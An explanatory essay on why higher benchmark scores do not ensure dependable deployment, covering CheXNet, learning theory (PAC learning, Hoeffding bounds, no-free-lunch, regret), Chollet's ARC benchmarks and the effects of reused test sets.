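# Why better benchmark scores do not guarantee dependable performance in deployment

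## Learning, benchmarks and the inference from a score to deployment

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a program that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" contains millions of numbers rather than a description of an infected lung. A training procedure adjusted those numbers until the program's answers mostly matched the answers supplied with a large set of past X-rays.

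Researchers usually demonstrate progress on a job with a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule that they use to rank models. The managers of a hospital thinking of buying the X-ray program want to know how it will perform in deployment, on their own patients and scanners, once doctors act on its output. The inference that a model with a higher benchmark score will work better in the hospital depends on several premises, which people often leave unstated.

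### What it means for a program to learn

The most widely quoted definition of learning comes from Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). Under this definition, a program learns if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by a performance measure P, improves with experience E. In Mitchell's example of a checkers program, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won in a world tournament, and E is the program's practice against itself.

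CheXNet is a medical image classifier that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues built at Stanford (2017). Its task T was to decide from one frontal chest X-ray whether it shows pneumonia. Its experience E was 98,637 X-rays, each with a yes-or-no label that software had extracted from a radiologist's written report. Its performance measure P was the F1 score, explained below, on a further 420 X-rays that four radiologists had labelled by hand. CheXNet scored 0.435. The radiologists, each marked against the other three and against CheXNet, averaged 0.387.

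The experience E included more than the X-rays. Rajpurkar and colleagues built their pneumonia detector from a model already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes pictures of dogs.

The checkers program is meant to win tournament games, so P measures the goal itself. For the X-ray classifier, CheXNet, P measures agreement with four radiologists on 420 images, which stands in for something harder to measure, its usefulness for reading X-rays in a clinic. Mitchell's lecture slides also raise the concern that E, the training experience, may not be representative of the performance goal. CheXNet has an obvious gap of this kind, since its training labels came from software processing text and its test labels from people looking at images.

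### The vocabulary of testing

A model is the trained program itself: an X-ray goes in, and a probability of pneumonia comes out. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to make a quantity called the loss small. The loss is a number for how bad an answer is. CheXNet's loss for an image X with correct label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) was

L(X, y) = −w₊ · y · log p(Y = 1 | X) − w₋ · (1 − y) · log p(Y = 0 | X)

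where p is the probability that the network assigns to each label. Only one of the two terms is ever in play, because either y or 1 − y is zero. Leaving the factor w₊ aside, an image that does show pneumonia costs the model about 0.1 if it gave pneumonia a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave 10%. The factor w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set and w₋ the share of positive ones, which makes the rarer class count for more. With one positive image in a hundred, a given error on a positive weighs 99 times as much as the same error on a negative.

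The training set contains the examples that the procedure learns from. The test set contains examples that the builders keep out of training and use only for scoring. Many builders keep a third portion, the validation set, for choosing among versions of the model. An example from Mitchell shows why the training and test sets need to be separate. A program learned rules from 9,714 records of pregnancies for identifying women at high risk of an emergency caesarean. One rule assigned a risk of 0.6 to women with no previous vaginal delivery, an abnormal second-trimester ultrasound and a badly positioned baby. In the training records, 26 of the 41 women who fitted the rule had the operation, or 63%. In the test records, 12 of 20 did, or 60%. The 60% is better evidence of the rule's accuracy, because the program had picked the rule for its fit to the training records.

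A distribution describes how likely different cases, and their correct answers, are to occur in a given setting. A children's clinic in January and a cancer ward in July have different distributions of chest X-rays. Statisticians call examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects another. A model's risk is its expected loss over a distribution, such as its error rate on all the X-rays a clinic could produce. Nobody can observe risk directly, so testers estimate it from the average loss on a sample.

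For diagnosis a bare error rate is a poor guide. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that a model flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 who do not have it. It is right about 890 patients, or 89%, which is worse than a model that flags nobody and is right about 900. Medical papers therefore report other figures:

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also recall) | share of the sick whom the model flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
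| Specificity | share of the healthy whom the model clears | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Precision | share of the flagged who are sick | 80 of 170, or 47% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.59 |

All of these measures depend on a threshold. The model outputs a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC) summarises that trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced another large X-ray collection, gives a sense of the usual range. On 500 studies labelled by radiologists, its model's AUC ranged from 0.85 for atelectasis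 (a partly collapsed lung) to 0.97 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

### How benchmarks became the measure of progress

An early use of benchmarks in computing was to choose which machine to buy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts that buyers ran the same program on several machines to find the most suitable one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the idea of a shared dataset for learning programs to Bill Highleyman, who outlined many of the principles in a doctoral thesis on handwritten characters around 1959 and mailed the data to other researchers.

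Benchmark testing caught on because it helped researchers get funding. Grantees of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of early AI research, often overpromised. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. By the mid-1980s funders had grown wary. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes how a DARPA programme manager, Charles Wayne, got speech recognition funded again by proposing shared datasets and regular scoring. The first dataset was TIMIT, released on CD-ROM in December 1988, which contained ten sentences from each of 630 speakers and was divided into a training part and a test part. Researchers at first objected to two tests a year, but they were soon running tests themselves every hour.

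In 1987, a doctoral student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers were already splitting data into training and test sets, but reusing the same datasets as benchmarks was new, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, followed in 1998. Early in 1999, error rates on its informal leaderboard ranged from 12% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for the best neural network. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%. The yearly ImageNet competition later provided a benchmark for photographs, and the reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The 2012 winner, a neural network called AlexNet, convinced much of the field that neural networks were the most promising approach.

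Since then benchmarks have become almost obligatory. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the researchers Koch and Peterson, who argue that when only a record score earns a high-status publication, the safe choice is to make small improvements to a proven method. Executives cite benchmark scores to shareholders. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went in part to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis for protein-structure models that had far outperformed every earlier method on a benchmark challenge. Benchmarks deserve some of this status. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the critics' complaints but still concludes that benchmarks drove real advances, chiefly because models tend to rank similarly across datasets even when their scores differ.

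### Tasks and learning problems

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on how machine learning evaluations go wrong, distinguishes between tasks, learning problems and benchmarks, which helps in interpreting these numbers. A task is a problem stated abstractly, usually in words, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and it need not have a single true definition. A learning problem consists of one dataset of inputs and outputs and one metric, which together define it completely. A benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task.

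Many different learning problems can represent the same task. CheXNet was trained and tested on images from the public collection ChestX-ray14 and scored with F1. In 2018 the Radiological Society of North America ran a competition on a subset of images from the same American source, but with new labels. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the suspicious patches, and entrants had to locate the patches as well as detect the disease. More than 1,400 teams took part, and *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) puts the best scores at about 0.25. Both problems are called pneumonia detection, but their scores are on different scales, so 0.25 should not be read as a worse result than CheXNet's 0.435.

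A model's score can vary widely between datasets even when the metric stays the same. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tested one model, MedSigLIP, at screening for tuberculosis on several collections of chest X-rays. With the same family of text prompts, its AUC was 0.976 on Montgomery, 0.907 on Shenzhen and 0.800 on TBX11K. The score also depends on the reference labels. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), one model scores 0.94 or 0.85 depending on which labels are treated as correct. A number for how well a model screens for tuberculosis is therefore meaningful only for a specified dataset, set of labels and metric. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about photographs. They argue that the statement that the best accuracy for image classification is 95% is neither true nor false, because the figure is so sensitive to the data.

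### What a benchmark fixes and what it leaves open

In Mitchell's terms, the makers of a benchmark fix the task T and the performance measure P and tie both to one dataset. In a pneumonia benchmark, for example, T narrows from detecting pneumonia to reproducing the dataset's labels for its images, and P becomes one formula applied to one test set.

Competitors on a benchmark mostly choose their own training data (E), which can change a score as much as any clever method. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) compared three classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on the same in-house X-rays. The classifier trained on public American data had an AUC of 0.728. Training on local images gave an AUC of 0.858 when software extracted the labels from the radiology reports, and 0.934 when human readers provided them. The researchers knew what data each classifier had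 been trained on. Hardt points out that with models trained on much of the internet, testers neither know nor control what data the models have already been trained on, and a weaker model may score higher simply because its training prepared it better for the test.

Benchmark scores also leave out E, the experience in Mitchell's definition, in another way. Mitchell defined learning as a change in performance with more experience, but a benchmark usually measures performance once, after that experience has ended. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet, kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation set, and tested that. The X-rays it processed afterwards would not have altered it. In use, such a model resembles the ordinary software that Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction* contrasts with machine learning, such as a shopping website that keeps applying the same business logic.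 Some systems keep learning after release, but then the score describes only the version tested.

A rise in the best score on a leaderboard therefore doesn't show learning in Mitchell's sense. The best AUC for pneumonia on ChestX-ray14 rose from 0.633 to 0.713 to 0.768 over three papers, all from 2017. Each score came from a different model built by a different team, so the rise reflects better methods rather than one program improving with experience.

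### Seven premises between a score and a deployment

*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.916 on CXR-LT 2023, a benchmark for finding diseases on chest X-rays. The previous leading model scored 0.850. To conclude from these scores that patients would be better off with the new model, a hospital manager would have to make further assumptions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such reasoning as M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M on a set of models F support a conclusion I only together with some assumptions A. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. Estimating a model's error on further data of the same kind requires few, while concluding that people should act on its output requires many, including some about fairness and side effects that no test set contains. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the argument to a bridge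 with several spans, an image they borrow from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing. If one assumption fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others hold. If seven assumptions each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of one another, the chance that all seven held would be just under 48%.

For the step from a benchmark score to dependable performance in deployment, the assumptions are these:

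1. The score estimates performance on the benchmark's own distribution. A fresh batch of X-rays from the same source would give roughly 0.916 again. For that, the test images must have played no part in building the model, must be an i.i.d. sample, and must be numerous enough for luck to average out.

2. Deployment has nearly the same distribution. The hospital's patients, scanners and rates of disease are close enough to those behind the benchmark for the figure to apply there.

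3. Models with equal scores behave alike where it matters. If two models both reach 0.916, the manager can buy either one, and a retrained version with the same score can replace the one that the testers examined.

4. The score measures the ability the task needs. The model earns its 0.916 by picking up signs of disease in the image, and the labels and the metric capture what a doctor would count as doing that well.

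5. A high average means few costly failures. The remaining errors are rare or mild enough to live with, and they do not pile up among the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

6. Correct output leads to better outcomes. The output reaches a doctor in time, the doctor gives it the right weight and treats the patient differently as a result, and the patient does better than he or she otherwise would have.

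7. All this stays true after release. Scanners, patients and diseases may change, and doctors may change their habits because the model is there, without upsetting any of the other six premises. The model also behaves with real patients as it behaved under test.

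## What learning theory guarantees and what it assumes

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program that does well on past examples will do well on new ones. It applies mostly to the first of the seven premises, that a score estimates performance on the benchmark's own distribution. Its theorems are exact, but most assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

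### Risk and empirical risk

Let D be a distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is a case, such as an X-ray, and Y is its correct answer. In symbols, the risk of a model f, or its expected loss over D, is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is the loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the error rate. Empirical risk is the average loss on n actual examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

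A model that misjudges 110 of 1,000 patients has an empirical risk of 0.11 on those patients. A program can reach an empirical risk of zero by memorising its training examples, so a low empirical risk on past cases does not by itself justify relying on a model for new ones.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, supplied a definition of learning about which one can prove theorems. In Valiant's model, a learner sees examples of a concept, which turn up with whatever frequencies nature gives them, and has to produce a program that recognises the concept. Later writers named the idea probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Its usual modern form is this:

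A class of rules is PAC learnable if a single algorithm meets the following condition for every rule c in the class, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given enough i.i.d. examples from D labeled by c, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose risk is at most ε.

The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ but not on D. Valiant set both ε and δ to 1/h, using a single parameter h, and required the algorithm to run in time polynomial in h and the size of the problem.

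"There is an algorithm" comes first, so a single algorithm must work for every rule and distribution that follows, and its designer cannot adjust it to a particular hospital. "Every rule c in the class" limits the guarantee to cases where the true connection between X-rays and pneumonia is one of the rules under consideration. "Every distribution" means that the patients may be any mix, and the learner doesn't need to know the mix. The number ε is how approximate the result may be. With ε = 0.05, the rule may be wrong about up to 5% of future cases. The number δ limits the chance that the training sample is so unrepresentative that the algorithm returns a worse rule. With δ = 0.05, this may happen with up to one training sample in 20, and there may be no sign of it in the sample.

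The same D appears twice in the definition, once as the source of the training examples and once inside the risk. Valiant's example of an urn of marbles shows why this matters. Suppose the marbles are of S types, in unknown proportions, and a learner draws them at random. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the chance is better than 1 − 1/h that the types still unseen make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, 2,921 draws are enough to be 99% sure of having seen the types of 99% of the marbles, whatever the proportions. But if the learner then draws from a second urn, in which an unseen type makes up half the marbles, it will fail to recognise half of what it draws. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the first urn.

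A small medical example gives an idea of how many examples PAC learning takes. Suppose that doctors record 20 yes-or-no findings for each patient and that the correct rule for some diagnosis is a combination such as "fever and cough and no rash". Each finding is either required, ruled out or ignored, which makes 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. A rule with a risk above ε agrees with n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any bad rule among N possible rules survives all n examples is therefore at most N · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

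n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, n is 500. So 500 patients are enough to choose among 3.5 billion rules, because the number of rules enters the formula only as a logarithm.

### Empirical risk minimisation

In medicine there is seldom a rule that fits every patient. Builders can still pick the rule with the lowest average loss on the training examples, a method Vladimir Vapnik called empirical risk minimisation. CheXNet's training approximated this method by making the average loss on its training X-rays small.

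The method is safe if, for every rule in the class at once, the empirical risk lies within ε of the true risk. Let g be the rule that the builders pick and b the rule with the lowest true risk. Then

R(g) ≤ R̂(g) + ε ≤ R̂(b) + ε ≤ R(b) + 2ε

The middle step holds because g has the lowest empirical risk of any rule in the class. The result guarantees g's performance only relative to the best rule in the class. If even the best rule errs on 30% of patients, g will err on roughly 30% too.

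In 1971 Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when a class with infinitely many rules has error rates on training examples close to those on new cases from the same distribution. Their condition uses what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the rules in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, the rules that flag every patient whose temperature exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule flags the cooler of two patients and clears the hotter one. When the dimension is finite, enough examples bring the two error rates close together for every rule in the class, whatever the distribution. Large neural networks, however, can fit even randomly assigned labels, and the classical bounds for such rich classes are usually too loose to be useful, so developers rely on a test set instead.

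### What a test set guarantees

Suppose that builders have finished a model f and then test it on n fresh i.i.d. examples, using a loss between 0 and 1. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the average of n such independent numbers rarely lies far from its expected value:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

Testers usually want to fix the chance δ of a misleading test and find the margin ε. Setting 2 · e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2/δ), and so

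ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is √(ln(2/0.05) / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model errs on 5% of the test cases, its risk lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence.

The margin depends only on n and δ, not on the number of weights in the model or anything else about its workings. It is the same for a simple checklist and the largest neural network, which is why testing is so useful for models that nobody understands in detail. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 100 cases it is 13.6 points. With 420, the size of CheXNet's test set, it would be 6.6 points for plain accuracy. (F1 is not an average of separate losses, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly.) These margins are wider than necessary for models that rarely err. At an error rate of 5% on 10,000 cases, the standard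 approximation gives about 0.4 points.

The derivation assumes that the test cases are independent of one another and of the model. Ten X-rays of one patient are not ten independent draws. A team that uses one test set to pick the best of many models needs a wider margin of error, because the chosen model then depends on the test cases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a flawless test on 10,000 cases measures performance only on the distribution the cases came from. Suppose a model errs on 2% of X-rays from fixed machines and 40% of those from portable ones. If portable machines took 5% of the benchmark's images, the risk is 3.9%. In a ward where they take half the images, it is 21%. The 1.4-point margin around the benchmark figure is correct, but it does not apply to the ward. Theorists have bounds for a changed distribution, but these require some knowledge of how it has changed.

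The guarantee also allows a high error rate in a subgroup. A model might be wrong about 500 of 10,000 test patients, including 120 of the 200 who have a rare lung disease. Its error rate would be 5% overall and 60% for that group. Testers can discover this by checking the 200 separately, but only if somebody recorded who had the disease, and the margin of error would be 9.6 percentage points instead of the 1.4 for all 10,000.

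The guarantee provides even less for a single patient. A risk of 5% is the frequency of errors over many draws from D, so a model with that risk could be wrong about every patient with a certain implant and right about all the others. A doctor looking at one X-ray wants to know the chance of error for that patient, which depends on features that the test averages over.

### No free lunch

The PAC example needed only 500 patients because it assumed that the correct rule was a simple combination of findings. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, covers the case without such an assumption. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) summarises the version for optimisation, which states that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

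For example, three yes-or-no findings give eight types of patient. Suppose the training data give the correct diagnosis for six of them. The diagnosis for each of the other two could be yes or no, which makes four possible pairs. Whatever an algorithm predicts for these two types, it gets both right under one pair, one right under two pairs, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four pairs, it gets one out of two right, the same as guessing by coin flip. An algorithm that found the pattern in the six known types and then predicted the opposite would do just as well.

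So data alone never justify a prediction about unseen cases, and every successful learner relies on some assumption about the problem. The theorem's average gives equal weight to every conceivable assignment of answers, and almost all of those are as patternless as coin flips, so it does not show that algorithms perform equally well on real problems. With 20 findings there are about a million types of patient. If any assignment of diagnoses to those types were possible, the formula for PAC learning would require about 14.5 million examples, far more than the number of types. But real diseases have causes, and similar patients tend to have similar diagnoses.

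Chollet gives an example of how much such assumptions matter. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, a task similar to the navigation their brains evolved to do. When experimenters ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than one of the simplest algorithms, which always goes to the farthest remaining point.

Hoeffding's margin still holds under the no-free-lunch theorem because it concerns one finished model's error on more cases from the same distribution. The theorem challenges the stronger inference that a method that outperforms others on one benchmark problem will also do so on another. That inference requires the two problems to share some structure, which researchers have to argue for or test.

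### Learning without a fixed distribution

Online learning is a branch of the theory that drops the assumption of a fixed distribution altogether. Cases arrive one at a time, in any order, and an adversary may even have chosen them. The learner predicts, finds out the correct answer, and adjusts before the next case. Since there is no D, there is no risk to bound. Theorists bound the regret instead, which is the learner's total loss over T cases minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

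Regret = Σ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − min over f of Σ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ)

A standard method called Hedge gives each of N rules a weight. For each case, it picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights and follows it, then reduces the weights of the rules that were wrong. Over T cases, its expected regret, meaning how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule, is at most √(T · ln N / 2). With 100 rules and 10,000 cases, that is about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5 per hundred cases, whatever order the cases come in.

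This result is strong given how little it assumes, but it does not guarantee any absolute level of performance. If the best of the 100 rules errs on 40% of patients, the learner may err on 41.5%. The best *fixed* rule can also perform poorly when the world changes. Suppose one rule is right about the first 5,000 patients and wrong about the next 5,000, while a second rule does the reverse. Each errs half the time, so a learner that also errs half the time has zero regret relative to them.

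A hospital would also struggle to meet the method's conditions. The learner has to find out the correct answer after each case, but a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm or never be confirmed. The learner also has to keep updating, but CheXNet and most models like it stay fixed after training.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet argues that high skill at a known task is poor evidence of a general ability to learn, because developers can raise skill by building in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls priors, or by adding training data. In the extreme, a table could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, the table would master the game but be useless for anything that did not closely resemble its entries.

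OpenAI Five came fairly close to this in practice. The program trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. With a slight change of notation, the formula is

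I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

where θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training C that bring the system to that level, each with its probability p(C). P stands for the priors, E for the relevant new information that the system receives in training, and GD for generalisation difficulty. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task with the same difficulty, and one needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience combined, it earns half the score.

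Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of these quantities, is high when the simplest program that fits the training cases needs a lot of rewriting before it can handle the test cases. In Chollet's example, a learner sees the label "false" at −0.75 on a line and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails at −0.1, where the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet measures all three quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. No general method exists for computing that length, so nobody can calculate I exactly.

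Chollet accepts that a test of skill is the right measure when the only goal is to perform the task exactly as specified. A hospital that wants a pneumonia detector, for example, does not need it to learn other tasks, and may not mind if its skill came from training on a million X-rays. Chollet's argument applies to the hospital only to the extent that it will face situations the developers did not plan for, which happens often in practice.

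The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet does not claim that it is, and offers his definition as one useful guide among several possible ones. A more practical objection concerns the test he built on it.

### The ARC benchmarks in late 2026

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet designed to prevent developers from getting a high score just by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and its output, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. Every puzzle is different, and some stay private. The puzzles require no prior knowledge beyond basic notions, such as objects, counting and symmetry, that people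 have from early childhood.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet had conceded in 2019 that ARC's validity was not established, meaning nobody had shown that success on it predicts success at anything else.

AI systems have since largely solved the puzzles. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, contains only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved without training (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and four teams passed the 85% target. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), by another entrant, reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard and credits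 many design and training choices rather than any single idea.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The test, described in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), comes closer to Chollet's definition because it scores efficiency, requiring a system to finish games it has never seen in as few actions as people need. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

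That 99.9% came from a setup that preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, it scored 62.7%. The gap persists in newer results, where Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% under the standard setup, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under the standard setup, at 81.2%. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore describes a model together with the software around it.

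These results are strong evidence that current systems can learn unfamiliar games quickly, which a table of stored moves could not do. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game but not what it had already learned from enormous amounts of text and code. The part of that knowledge that helps with the games belongs in the denominator of the formula, though irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It is far less accurate than the winners, but might well beat some of them on skill per unit of prior knowledge and experience.

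### Which definition a benchmark score tests

A score on a fixed test set is evidence about risk, which is how well one finished model would do on more cases from the same distribution. PAC learnability is a property of an algorithm, so to test it, researchers would have to train the same algorithm many times on fresh samples from many distributions and count how often the error stayed below ε. A leaderboard usually shows the result of a single training run. Measuring regret would require a stream of cases and a model that updates after each one. Measuring efficiency in Chollet's sense would require a full account of what the model had learned before the test, and Hardt pointed out that testers do not have one for models trained on much of the internet.

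So if the first premise holds, the hospital manager who reads that a model has an AUC of 0.916 learns roughly how well it would rank more X-rays from the same source as the benchmark's.

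## Reused and leaked test data

Inferring deployment performance from a benchmark score assumes that the score estimates how the model would perform on more cases from the same source (Premise 1). Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this only if the test cases played no part in building or choosing the model. Researchers break that condition when they pick the best of many models by its test score, and far more seriously when the test questions and answers end up in the training data.

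### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose a team tests 1,000 models on the same 10,000 X-rays and keeps the one with the highest score. Luck affects every score, and it probably raised the winner's. The 1.4-point margin for a single model is therefore too narrow for the winner.

The union bound gives a wider margin that holds for all 1,000 models at once. Under this rule, the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For k models, Hoeffding's inequality becomes

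P(any score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2k · e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 models, 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40,000) / 20,000) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A million models would widen it only to 3.0 points, because the number of models, k, appears inside a logarithm. Shrinking the test set to 420 cases, the size of CheXNet's, would widen the margin for 1,000 models much more, to 11.2 points.

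This calculation assumes that the team chose all 1,000 models before seeing any scores. In practice, researchers use the scores to decide what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive choice. Adaptive overfitting occurs when these choices fit a model to the particular test cases and it does worse on new ones.

In an extreme example, a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random yes-or-no guesses for 10,000 cases. About half the sets score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The contestant reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on the test set, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined answers score about 60% on the test set but would be right only half the time on new cases.

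The 2.3-point margin does not cover this final vote, because the contestant used the scores to build the vote. The vote could have come out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, one for each pattern of reversed and unreversed sets. With that number as k, the margin is 18.7 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that the possible error grows in proportion to √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance, but can grow in proportion to √(k/n) for models chosen in response to earlier scores.

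*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a similar case from a physics contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. One team led the public ranking but fell to eighth place when the organisers scored the entries on separate data. The team said it had been adjusting its model semi-automatically to raise its public score.

### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

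By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. If adaptive overfitting were a serious problem in practice, it should have shown up on these two test sets.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. The CIFAR-10 images came from a larger collection sorted by keyword. An earlier version of the work, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), describes how the team matched the original mix of keywords, including the large share of stealth bombers among the airplanes. One researcher chose candidate pictures using the original instructions, and a second removed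 the unclear ones. The final set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the team took photographs from Flickr, paid online workers to mark those that showed the named object, and selected 10,000.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet:

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
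| CIFAR-10 | best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a standard network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The pattern of the accuracy drops suggests that reuse of the old test sets did not cause them. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their accuracy drop more on the new images, but it dropped less. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was approximately 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images corresponds to an improvement from 79.4% to 87.9% on the new ones. The models also ranked in almost the same order on the old and new images.

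Chance cannot explain the drops either, since the margin of error was about one point. Recht and colleagues attributed them to slightly harder images. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how often the workers had agreed that a photograph showed the named object. In the version closest to the original procedure, workers agreed 73% of the time on average, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old test set. At 85% agreement they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. A person would have accepted the images in all three versions as correctly labelled.

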